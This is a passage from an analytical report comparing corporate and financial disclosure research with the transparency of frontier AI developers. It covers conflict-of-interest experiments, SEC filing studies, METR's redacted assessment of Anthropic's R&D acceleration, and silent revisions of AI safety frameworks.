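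The advice was 29 dots too high on average when this arrangement wasn't disclosed and 92 too high when it was. Advisees who knew about the conflict said they trusted the advice less, but their distrust had no visible effect on their own estimates, which were 100 dots too high, compared with 14 for those who didn't know.

The advisers in that experiment could not avoid their conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein then ran the game with 101 new pairs and let the adviser choose between being paid for a high estimate and being paid for an accurate one. Without disclosure, 63 percent of advisers chose to be paid for a high estimate, compared with 33 percent when they had to disclose their choice. With disclosure, the average advice was 8 dots too high instead of 62, and the share of advisees who came within ten dots of the correct number rose from 14 to 35 percent. Most advisers who turned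 down the conflict gave ethical reasons, and on average they earned less as a result.

A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, added voluntary disclosure. In it, 39 percent of advisers accepted the conflict of interest when there was no disclosure, 16 percent when disclosure was mandatory and 23 percent when it was voluntary. The difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant. Voluntary disclosure may have worked this well because the experimenters told each advisee when an adviser had declined to disclose, so advisees didn't have to notice the silence themselves. SB 53's rule on outside evaluators works in a similar way for large developers.

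Evidence from medicine is mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* reviews studies of laws that make drug companies disclose their payments to doctors. A Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drug. The federal law that followed barely changed the average payment but concentrated the money on fewer doctors. Another study found that in states that posted the payments publicly, doctors who had accepted less than $100 received less afterwards, while those who had accepted more received more. That pattern would fit the experiments if disclosure deterred doctors who had little to lose by refusing but not the others. But drug companies may also have changed whom they wanted to pay.

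A frontier developer will always want its model to sell, so it resembles the advisers who could not avoid a conflict of interest. It can, however, hand the testing to someone with less at stake. The dot experiments suggest that requiring developers to disclose who did the testing could push them to do this, and that merely disclosing the conflict could make matters worse. A later paper, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), found that people were better able to discount biased advice when they saw it side by side with unbiased advice. For a system card, that would mean printing an outside evaluator's findings next to the developer's own.

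### A simulated market for AI systems

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, applied the same approach to AI products. Each of their 330 online participants made 30 decisions about whether a skin lesion was malignant, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. They could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90 percent of the time and poor ones 15 percent. The ten systems changed after every decision, so participants could not find a good one and keep using it.

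The researchers varied how many of the ten systems were poor (three, six or nine) and what information participants saw. Participants were not told which systems were poor. Some saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy score from outside testing, which was about 90 percent for every good system and for one in three of the poor ones. These high-scoring poor systems did badly in use because of flaws in their training data. A final group, in the market with nine poor systems, saw both the accuracy score and a rating of data quality, so they could identify the good system with certainty.

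Earlier studies of these tasks suggested that people would be right about 55 percent of the time on their own. Delegating to a system makes sense when it is likely to be right more often than that. The first two results columns below follow from the experiment's design.

| Poor systems among the ten | Chance that a random pick is right | Chance that a pick with a high accuracy score is right | Share of decisions people delegated | Extra correct answers in ten when people saw the score |
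|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 60% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 48% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 33% | 0.3 (not significant) |

The delegation figures combine people who saw the score with people who did not, because the score made no detectable difference to how often they delegated. In all three markets, however, people who saw it chose poor systems less often. In the market with six poor systems, the score made delegating a better choice than answering alone, and people who saw it got more answers right but did not delegate more often.

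Participants adjusted to the quality of the market, but far too little. They should nearly always have delegated when three systems were poor. When nine were poor, they should almost never have delegated unless they could see both ratings. They overestimated the number of poor systems in the best market and underestimated it in the other two, and their estimates barely improved over the 30 rounds.

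The score helped less as poor systems became more common. Erlei and colleagues suggest that ambiguous labels may have been harder to think about, or that the more capable participants had stopped delegating. Arithmetic also explains much of the decline, because a benchmark result is a weak guide in a market where most of the products that pass are bad. When there were nine poor systems, three of them and the one good system had high scores, so even someone who always chose a high-scoring system would pick a poor one three times out of four.

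Full disclosure raised delegation to 57.7 percent of decisions and added about three correct answers in ten compared with showing only names. But these participants still made more than four in ten decisions themselves, even though they could identify a system that was right 90 percent of the time. They gave up about 18 percent of what they could have earned, which implies that they were right only about half the time when they answered alone. Overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and distrust of AI could each explain this, and the experiment was not designed to distinguish among them.

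Erlei and colleagues conclude that regulators should favour a few usable facts over exhaustive transparency. Their results support requiring some disclosure, but give little reason to prefer partial disclosure to full disclosure. The study compared the two directly only in the market with nine poor systems, where full disclosure did far better. Full disclosure also meant just two ratings, both true and both next to the button that participants clicked, so the study can't show whether readers would cope with a system card that runs to hundreds of pages. It also measured quality as accuracy, and the person who chose badly bore the whole loss, whereas the AI laws are mainly about harm to others.

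### Students and professional readers

These participants were not much like regulators, journalists or professional evaluators. Participants in the AI market earned pennies for a right answer, advisees in the dot experiments won $5, and the receivers at Harvard had a minute to read each report. A government office can take weeks, hire specialists and ask the developer what a passage means. It also deals with the same few companies year after year, while the Harvard experiment matched people anonymously so nobody could build a reputation. One evaluator who spots a missing test can also tell everyone else, which no receiver in these games could do.

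Expertise does not remove every problem. Erlei and colleagues cite one study in which endoscopists combined AI advice sensibly with their own judgment, and another in which radiologists did so only when the AI's prediction was certain. Jin and colleagues cite research showing that overconfidence tends to increase with task difficulty, and judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon is much harder than adding 20 numbers. Students also learned to distrust nondisclosure through regular feedback, which professional readers of system cards lack.

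Experts may also have reasons to ignore information they could understand. In *Coordinated Inattention and Disclosure Complexity*, Qu, Williams and colleagues (2024) studied a game that rewards players for matching what others do, much as short-term traders profit by anticipating other traders. Players who could understand an extra disclosure were less likely to analyse it, especially when they thought others would not understand it. Regulators don't have this incentive, but journalists might if their readers won't follow a story about evaluation methods.

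The people writing the reports would also differ from the students in these experiments. In *Complex Disclosure*, students with a low number still stated it simply 16 percent of the time, and Jin and colleagues found some signs that a sense of fairness was the reason. A company has lawyers to review its wording and far more than a few dollars at stake. It also risks being caught in a false statement, which the students did not, because the games made lying impossible.

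## What public reports leave out when checked against private records

In the laboratory games, the experimenter knew every secret number and could count how often senders hid a bad one. Researchers can't do that from a real company's filing alone. A short list of foreign subsidiaries may mean that the company has few of them or that it left most of them out, and readers can't tell which from the list. Researchers can measure omission only where they find a second, fuller record of the same facts, and such records are rare. Economists have used tax returns, corrected accounts, and cyberattacks and frauds that outsiders exposed. For AI developers, the best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. In 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, let METR examine internal data about its research.

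### Subsidiaries in the tax records

A US public company must attach a list of its subsidiaries to its 10-K. It can omit smaller ones if together they make up no more than 10 percent of its assets or sales. It must also give the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) a complete list, with details such as each subsidiary's assets and earnings. Tax filings are private, and even the SEC cannot read them. A company can therefore report a large Cayman Islands subsidiary to the IRS and omit it from the public list without either agency noticing.

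Scott Dyreng, an accounting professor, explains in *Majority of Publicly Traded U.S. Multinational Firms Use Tax Havens*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, why public filings alone can't prove that a company left out subsidiaries it had to list. In 2009 he wrote a program to collect companies' subsidiary lists and put the data online. Some companies then drew bad publicity for using tax havens, and sometimes the number of subsidiaries they disclosed dropped drastically. But a company could reply that it had only stopped listing small subsidiaries it was never required to disclose.

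*Strategic Subsidiary Disclosure* (Dyreng, Hoopes and colleagues, 2020) used confidential IRS data to identify subsidiaries large enough that companies had to disclose them, then checked whether each one appeared in the 10-K. Most companies complied. Omissions were more likely when the subsidiary was in a tax haven and when the company was under heavier media scrutiny. About 8 percent of filings falsely suggested that a company had no operations in tax havens, according to Duke University's Fuqua School of Business. An earlier draft (Dyreng, Hoopes and colleagues, 2018) also reported that companies that omitted subsidiaries were more likely to misstate their financial results.

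The companies knew about the subsidiaries they left out, because they had already reported them to the IRS. A few omissions may be innocent, since tax and accounting rules can differ on what counts as a subsidiary and how large it is. The link between omissions and media scrutiny is only a correlation, and journalists may pursue the companies with more to hide. If scrutiny does cause omissions, a developer that expects reporters to quote its system card has more reason to leave out an embarrassing result.

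The penalties for omitting a subsidiary are small, so the high rate of compliance is encouraging. But this rule is easy to follow, and easy to check with the right records, because it sets a clear 10 percent threshold, which few topics in a safety framework have.

### Problems that surfaced later

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, public companies must assess their internal controls, the routine checks that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts, and report any material weakness. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, examined how many companies do so. They studied companies that had restated their accounts to correct errors caused by weak controls, and checked the control reports these companies had filed while the accounts were still wrong.

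In a sample of companies whose weak controls had led to an error that was later caught, only about a third had reported a weakness at the time, and the proportion fell over the years studied. Companies that needed to raise outside money were less likely to report one. Companies that had recently changed managers or auditors were more likely to, perhaps because newcomers can blame a weakness on their predecessors. Some of the companies that reported nothing may not have known about the problem until the error came out, while others left it out deliberately. The figure may be different for companies whose weak controls didn't lead to an error, or whose errors nobody caught.

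*Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (2015), a follow-up by Rice, Weber and Wu, examined what happened to these companies after they restated. Those that had reported their weak controls in advance were more likely to face class-action lawsuits and to lose their managers and auditors than those that had not. An earlier warning makes it harder for managers to claim that they didn't know about the problem. An AI developer that records a doubt about its own safeguards takes a similar risk, so a regulator that wants candid risk reports would have to make sure that developers aren't penalized more for reporting doubts than for withholding them.

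*Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks they withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share prices fell by about 0.7 percent in the month of discovery for disclosed attacks and about 3.6 percent for withheld ones. Amir and colleagues concluded that managers tend to withhold the more severe attacks, as the theory of disclosure cut-offs predicts. They estimated from these falls that managers disclose an attack only when investors already think there is about a 40 percent chance that one has happened.

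Part of the larger fall may be investors punishing the company for concealing the attack. The study could only include withheld attacks that outsiders discovered, and outsiders are more likely to discover a big attack than a small one, so the withheld attacks in the sample may be worse than withheld attacks in general. The data come from before 2023, when the SEC added serious cyberattacks to the events that require a Form 8-K.

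*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2024) estimates how much corporate fraud goes undetected. It uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, which fell in 2002 after the scandal at its client Enron. Andersen's other clients all had to hire new auditors at once, and those auditors, investors and the press had strong reason to examine the old accounts closely.

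Suppose a share F of all large companies are committing fraud. Outsiders detect a fraction d of these frauds in normal times and a larger fraction D under the extra scrutiny. They then catch a share dF of ordinary companies and DF of Andersen's former clients. Dividing the first share by the second cancels F and leaves d/D, which came to about one-third. D cannot be more than 1, so d cannot be more than this ratio, and at least two frauds in three go undetected in normal times. If the scrutiny of Andersen's clients exposed only 80 percent of their frauds, the normal detection rate would be about 27 percent.

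Dyck and colleagues combined this ratio with the number of known frauds and estimated that about 10 percent of large public companies commit securities fraud in a given year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 7 to 14 percent. The method assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. If they were more dishonest, the method understates the share of fraud that normally comes to light. Eisenberg and Macey found in 2004 that Andersen's clients were not significantly more likely to restate their accounts than clients of the other large audit firms, which supports the assumption but doesn't prove it.

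These companies all had outside auditors in the years when the frauds went unnoticed. A second examination, by people who had not approved the accounts the first time, exposed more of the frauds. The handful of organisations that evaluate frontier models have not had their work re-examined in this way, so nobody can make the same calculation for AI.

### What companies black out of contracts

Companies can also omit information openly. The SEC requires them to file their material contracts, such as a license for a drug or a supply agreement with a major customer, but lets them black out some of the terms. They typically redact prices, royalty rates, quantities and technical specifications. Until 2019, a company had to apply to the SEC first. Now it can redact terms without applying if they are immaterial and it treats them as confidential, but it must give the SEC the full text on request.

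*Redacted Disclosure* (Verrecchia and Weber, 2006) found that companies in more competitive industries redacted more, as one would expect if they worried that disclosure would help their competitors. *Redacting Proprietary Information at the Initial Public Offering* (Boone, Floros and Johnson, 2016) found that almost 40 percent of companies selling shares to the public for the first time redacted something. The companies that redacted appeared to have secrets to protect from rivals. Compared with other companies' shares, theirs were first sold at a deeper discount to the price they fetched once trading began, so the owners raised less money than they could have.

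Investors could see when these companies had redacted a term, and they paid less as a result, so a company had reason to redact only when keeping the term secret was worth more than the discount. But researchers generally see the same redacted contract as everyone else, so they cannot rule out that some of the missing terms were just bad news.

### Two versions of Anthropic's August report

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The August 2026 edition ran to 186 pages and revealed that the company had a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). It also covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters for safety because a developer whose models help build their successors could reach dangerous capabilities sooner than outsiders expect. Benzinga's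 *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production software, and that research was significantly faster as a result but not yet twice as fast.

METR read a private version of the same report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how it differed from the public version. In private, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private figures was 1.97, and thought that calling it roughly two would have been more informative than calling it less than two.

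The public wording accurately described the central estimate of 1.97. But to be confident that the speed-up was below 2, Anthropic would have had to measure it to within about 1.5 percent, and nobody can measure it nearly that precisely. Readers of the public version could learn that the speed-up was large and that Anthropic put it below 2, but not how close to 2 the estimate was or that Anthropic thought the true figure might be higher.

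The omission affected a judgment about safety. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

METR (2026) found a smaller discrepancy in the previous edition, the February 2026 report. Anthropic had summarized a staff survey in a way that counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests, and said that the report's evidence would not have established this. Anthropic had relied heavily on non-public material, such as internal evaluations and monitoring, which it only summarized in the report. METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"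 section* that it did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that material out.

### METR's own estimate

METR published its main findings in November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked on the assessment for eleven weeks with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

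METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence was an index combining scores from many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

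Outsiders could not have worked out the same trend from released models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only released models could argue that capabilities had jumped once and then kept growing at the old pace. With the scores of unreleased models included, a lasting acceleration looked more likely.

METR's estimate does not by itself contradict what Anthropic published in August. Anthropic described how much AI assistance sped up its research, while METR compared the overall rate of improvement, whatever its cause, with that of an earlier period. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Eighty percent of a doubling is a speed-up of about 1.8 times, which is below 2. METR was also describing October, by which time Anthropic's models may have sped up its work further. Anthropic had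 expressed more doubt in private, which is a better reason to think that the August report understated the acceleration.

The uncertainty also makes this case harder to judge than the missing subsidiaries. Dyreng and colleagues could look up the right answer in tax records, but METR, even with extensive internal data, could only narrow the answer to a range of 1.3 to 3. METR did not try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information.

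### Why Anthropic redacted the evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from METR's assessment, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR reported that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can examine the benchmark calculation and see how much it depends on METR's choices, but they cannot check the rest of the argument, including the evidence on whether anything is likely to slow the acceleration.

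Mowshowitz infers that the unpublished case for acceleration is stronger than the published one. That may be right, but METR said much of the redacted evidence had multiple plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it too.

Anthropic said that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The risk described here is partly an ordinary proprietary cost, since a competitor that knows Anthropic's bottlenecks has a good idea of where to spend money. In a letter to a committee of the British Parliament, the company's head of UK and Ireland called the material "highly commercially sensitive" (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

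The same reason can also be a safety argument. Copying a safeguard can make a competitor's users safer, but copying a faster way to build more capable models may leave the public worse off, particularly if AI is already advancing too quickly for developers to control. White's letter cited a September call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for companies to "pace the frontier". On that view, publishing the evidence of rapid progress could speed it up further.

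Outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed to a given redaction, because both are reasons to withhold information. The safety argument is strongest for technical details that would help someone train a model. It is weaker for an estimate of how fast algorithms are improving overall, from which competitors could learn what is possible but not how to do it. It hardly applies to the wording of the August report. The statement that the speed-up might exceed 2 contains no method anyone could copy, and Anthropic let METR publish it in November.

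That decision also counts against the idea that Anthropic was trying to hide the conclusion. It let METR publish a higher estimate than its own and criticize its report, and it said it broadly agreed with the findings. Unlike companies that omit tax-haven subsidiaries, Anthropic disclosed the embarrassing fact but withheld much of the support for it. It also volunteered for the review, so it may well be more open than developers that have not allowed anything similar, and one company's case can't show how much the industry leaves out.

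Anthropic redacted far more than the SEC would accept in a filed contract, where a company may redact only immaterial information. SB 53 lets developers redact even the most important evidence in a published framework or transparency report, as long as they can justify it on one of the permitted grounds.

### Access and independence

METR has reviewed Anthropic's work under several arrangements, and the redactions were heaviest where METR had the most access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed that review and did neither. But the review was fairly light and relied only on the internal risk report, and an evaluator who sees less raw data has less to disclose that a company would want removed. For an earlier report,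 on the risk that models might sabotage the company's work, Anthropic had shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). An evaluator with both drafts can judge whether each deletion was justified, which readers of the final version cannot do.

When most of the evidence is missing, readers have to trust the evaluator. METR wrote that readers must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal", Brinsa reports. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies, and that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict checked the person's work. A financial auditor who depends on a client for future business faces similar pressure, but the client can't choose which of the auditor's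 reasons to publish.

Before the assessment came out, Ajeya Cotra argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the field can't develop safety standards while it has to rely on opaque judgment. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. She was concerned that companies do not yet make structured, standardized claims about risk that an auditor could verify or refute, and that nobody has settled how to measure the danger of losing control of AI. If so, giving one trusted evaluator confidential access is a poor substitute for publication, because other researchers need the evidence to find out which methods work.

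### Confidential copies for public bodies

A regulator or parliament can receive information without passing it to competitors. On November 27, 2026, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee that covers business and technology, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. White refused on December 4, accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this "a trade-off". Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a reason not to publish material does not rule out showing it to a committee in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

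Byrne's distinction weakens both of Anthropic's reasons. A committee doesn't train models, so competitors would gain only if the document leaked. Leaks are a real risk, and a parliamentary office may protect files less well than an AI company does, but Anthropic could reduce that risk by letting members read the document in a secure room. White's letter did not discuss such options.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, recommend a similar split, with developers publishing redacted or high-level summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties. For models they use internally, developers would report benchmark scores at each major update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. Where exact figures on computing power would reveal too much, they could publish normalized figures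 that still show a trend. Charnock and colleagues note that neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code of Practice specifies what developers should disclose about internally used models. They also concede that a summary can't remove every reason to withhold information, since a developer may fear what the regulator will think.

The unredacted texts that SB 53 makes developers keep would help an investigator see what had been redacted. They would be less useful against omissions like the one in the August report, where Anthropic gave the public a less complete statement without marking a gap. The law also cannot preserve evidence that nobody collected. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the work midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

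## What studies of the text show about length, boilerplate and unannounced changes

Readers can miss facts that a company has published. Investors and regulators have complained for years that annual reports are too long and too generic. To help test whether this "disclosure overload" hides information, researchers can count the words in decades of SEC filings, see how often people open them, and check whether share prices respond to what they contain. The oldest AI safety frameworks date only from 2023, but one researcher has already compared successive versions commitment by commitment.

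### How annual reports grew

Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, analysed 75,991 annual reports that 10,452 companies filed between 1996 and 2013. Over that time the median report grew from about 23,000 words to nearly 50,000. ThinkAdvisor's *Why You Should Read Those Boring 10-K Filings* (2018) shows faster growth, with the typical 10-K rising from about 15,000 words in 1995 to more than 60,000 in 2017.

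Much of the text was standard wording or repeated from the previous report. Dyer and colleagues counted a sentence as boilerplate if it contained a four-word phrase that was extremely common across all companies that year. They called a sentence "sticky" if it contained an eight-word phrase from the same company's previous report. In the median report, 29 percent of the words were in boilerplate sentences and about two-thirds were in sticky ones. The amount of each roughly tripled over the period, while names, places, dates and numbers became rarer relative to the length of the text. These measures are crude, since a company may repeat a sentence that is still true.

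Companies might have written more because they had become larger or more complicated. But the trend was much the same among companies that were in the sample throughout, and it survived controls for size, debt, number of business lines and other characteristics. Dyer and colleagues then used software that groups words which tend to occur together, and sorted the text into 150 topics. Three topics grew far more than the rest:

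- fair value and impairment, meaning estimates of what assets are worth now (about 4,300 more words at the median)
- internal controls (2,200)
- risk factors (2,100)

Only three topics grew by more than 600 words, and each jumped when a new rule took effect. The rules were an accounting standard on fair value, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and the SEC's 2005 requirement that companies list their risk factors.

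Dyer and colleagues conclude that these three topics account for virtually all of the growth. That may be too strong, because the three increases add up to about 8,600 words, while the median report grew by about 27,000. The medians of the parts need not add up to the median of the whole, though, and growth in a topic that only a few companies discuss would not show up in a median. Still, the timing makes it hard to doubt that new rules were a major cause. Companies also seldom deleted old text when they added new text.

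Even companies whose business had little to do with the rule wrote more about these topics, often in boilerplate. They did this less with fair value, where they seem to have felt freer to omit immaterial information. SB 53's list of ten topics could have the same effect on safety frameworks, though the effect may be smaller because the few companies the law covers build similar products and most of the topics are relevant to all of them.

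None of this shows that shorter reports would be better. In one of the study's regressions, companies with a loss wrote about 26 percent more than similar companies with a profit, and wrote less specifically. They may have been trying to obscure the loss, or they may have had more to explain. Miller (2017), in *Discussion of "the evolution of 10-K textual disclosure"*, cautions against drawing strong conclusions from any one of the study's findings.

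### How many people open a filing

Very few people open a 10-K when it comes out. In *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors*, Loughran and McDonald (2017) used server logs from the SEC's database for 2003 to 2012 and found that investors requested the average public company's annual report 28.4 times immediately after it was filed. According to Advisor Perspectives' *Who Reads Financial Reports* (2018), that figure covers the filing day and the day after, and the median company had nine requests on the filing day. Companies without publicly traded shares had almost as many requests as companies with them. Loughran and McDonald took the low numbers as a sign that investors generally don't research the companies they buy.

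To count human readers, researchers have to filter out downloads by computer programs, and their methods differ. Ryans compared three methods in *Using the EDGAR log file data set* and found that their counts for sample 10-Ks could differ by up to 27 percent. Raising 28.4 by that much gives only 36, so the choice of method doesn't change the conclusion. The logs also miss anyone who read the report on the company's own website or through a paid data service, which is a bigger limitation.

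A low reader count doesn't prove that information gets lost, because nine people might be enough to move the price if they are the right readers. A more useful test is whether the price comes to reflect the report's contents.

### Specific and generic risk descriptions

A company can warn that "the loss of a key supplier could harm our business", or name the supplier and give its share of the company's parts. In *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) used an algorithm to score how specific companies' risk factors were. After they controlled for other differences between companies, they found that the market reacted more strongly to 10-Ks with more specific risk factors. Analysts also seemed better able to assess a company's underlying risk when its risk factors were specific.

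Companies that had more to lose from revealing information to competitors wrote less specific risk factors. Boilerplate can therefore let a company cover a required topic without telling its competitors much. The link between specificity and market reactions is only a correlation, however. A company that has just run into a definite problem has something specific to write about, and the problem itself could move its share price.

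Detail can also reassure people more than it should. *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures* reports controlled experiments in which more specific descriptions of a risk's causes made investors more willing to invest, because the risk seemed more knowable. A system card that explains in detail how someone might misuse a model could likewise lead readers to think the developer has the risk under control, whether or not its safeguards work.

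### "Lazy Prices"

If most of a 10-K repeats last year's, the changed passages should be the ones to read. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) tested whether investors notice these changes by comparing US companies' quarterly and annual filings from 1995 to 2014 with earlier filings by the same company.

They measured similarity in four ways. Two measures compare how often each word appears in the two documents. The third counts the fewest edits that would turn one document into the other, and the fourth divides the number of words added or deleted by the total. Suppose one report contains the sentence "We expect demand to increase" and the next has "We expect worldwide demand to increase". The third measure counts one edit. Cosine similarity, a common measure based on word counts, equals 1 when the word counts are identical. When no word repeats within a sentence, it is the number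 of shared words divided by the square root of the product of the two sentence lengths, which here is 5/√(5 × 6), or 0.91.

These measures don't capture meaning. "We expect demand to decrease" has a similarity score of 0.8 with the original sentence, so reversing the forecast counts as only a slightly bigger change than adding "worldwide". Cohen and colleagues could therefore sort companies by how much text each had rewritten without deciding whether the news was good or bad.

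They then calculated what an investor would have earned by buying shares in the companies whose filings had changed least and shorting those whose filings had changed most (borrowing and selling the shares, which pays off if the price falls). According to NBER's *Are Investors Inattentive to SEC-Mandated Corporate Reports?* (2018), a summary of an earlier version, the strategy earned an abnormal return of 34 to 58 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) a month over the following year, or about 4 to 7 percent a year. When they looked only at changes in the risk factors section, the return was 188 basis points a month, or more than 22 percent a year.

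Share prices did not react when the filings came out. They then drifted for up to 18 months and did not bounce back, which suggests that investors were slowly catching up with real news. The changes in the filings also predicted companies' later earnings, profitability, news announcements and bankruptcies. By the study's measure of tone, more than 86 percent of the changes were negative.

Inattention is a more likely explanation for a return this large than compensation for some risk that the standard adjustments missed. Download logs show that where investors had downloaded a company's current and previous 10-K together, the price reacted more at the time of filing and drifted less afterwards, as one would expect if the people comparing the two documents found the news. Traders who have read the study can now run the same comparison, so the return may have shrunk since 2014.

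The result seems compatible with the finding of Hope and colleagues that markets react more to specific risk factors, because a reader can see that a passage is specific just by reading it, but also needs last year's report to spot a change. "Lazy Prices" shows that investors were slow to use changes that anyone could have found, and that the share price, on which the securities system relies, can take more than a year to reflect them. It didn't test whether a shorter report would have helped.

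### "Silent Revision"

Developers often change their safety frameworks, and only the current version sets out what they now promise. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every retrievable public version from the twelve developers that published a framework after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Seven of them had published at least two versions. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments, defined as statements that the developer does or will do something, ranging in strength from "must" to "may".

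Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who had to act, how strongly it bound the developer, what the developer would disclose, or what followed from a result. Better wording or a new section number didn't count. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post, would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. There were three possible answers:

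- Announced: the account identified the change and its direction, at least for the group of commitments it belonged to.
- Partially announced: the account mentioned the commitment or its group, but not the direction or substance of the change.
- Silent: the account did not mention it at all.

xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so the rates cover the other eight pairs, with 392 material changes. Of these, 118 were silent and 134 were partially announced. The strict version of the silent revision rate counts both:

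(118 + 134) / 392 = 64%

The lenient version counts only the changes that the account never mentioned:

118 / 392 = 30%

| Revision | Words in the developer's account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 4,710 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 14,274 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 1,971 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 863 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
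| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 358 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 1,353 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, version 1 to February 2026 | 291 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 2,139 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

Longer accounts were not noticeably more complete. Anthropic wrote more than 14,000 words about version 3.0, mostly to explain its reasons, but did not mention 27 changes, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind's list of changes in version 3.1 had 358 words and the lowest rates of omission. Accounts with more separate items tended to have lower rates, but eight pairs are too few to be sure.

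The rate also depends on how finely the coder divides a document. A changelog that describes a whole section in one line will be counted as missing more changes if the coder splits the section into ten commitments instead of three. When Zhu counted sections instead of commitments, the strict rate fell to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20 percent.

### Which changes developers announce

Developers weakened existing commitments more often than they strengthened them. Across all twelve pairs, Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments, of which 230, or 75 percent, weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. This figure doesn't measure how much weaker the frameworks became overall, because it excludes 173 new commitments. If every addition counted as a strengthening, the share would drop to about 48 percent. Zhu also counted changes that both weakened and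 strengthened a commitment as weakenings, but excluding them only lowers the 75 percent figure to 70 percent.

Some revisions weakened commitments by removing a number that outsiders could have checked. DeepMind had defined one danger threshold as AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" compared with 2020–2024. The later version compares progress with "historical rates" and gives no figure, and DeepMind's announcement described its threshold definitions as "sharpened". xAI replaced a maximum dishonesty rate on a named test with general language about acceptable risk. OpenAI also dropped its promise to keep enabling external research and government access. Its next version kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and OpenAI did not mention the change in its twelve-item changelog.

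Other developers were more open about changes. Meta, for example, stated in its changelog that it had changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations."

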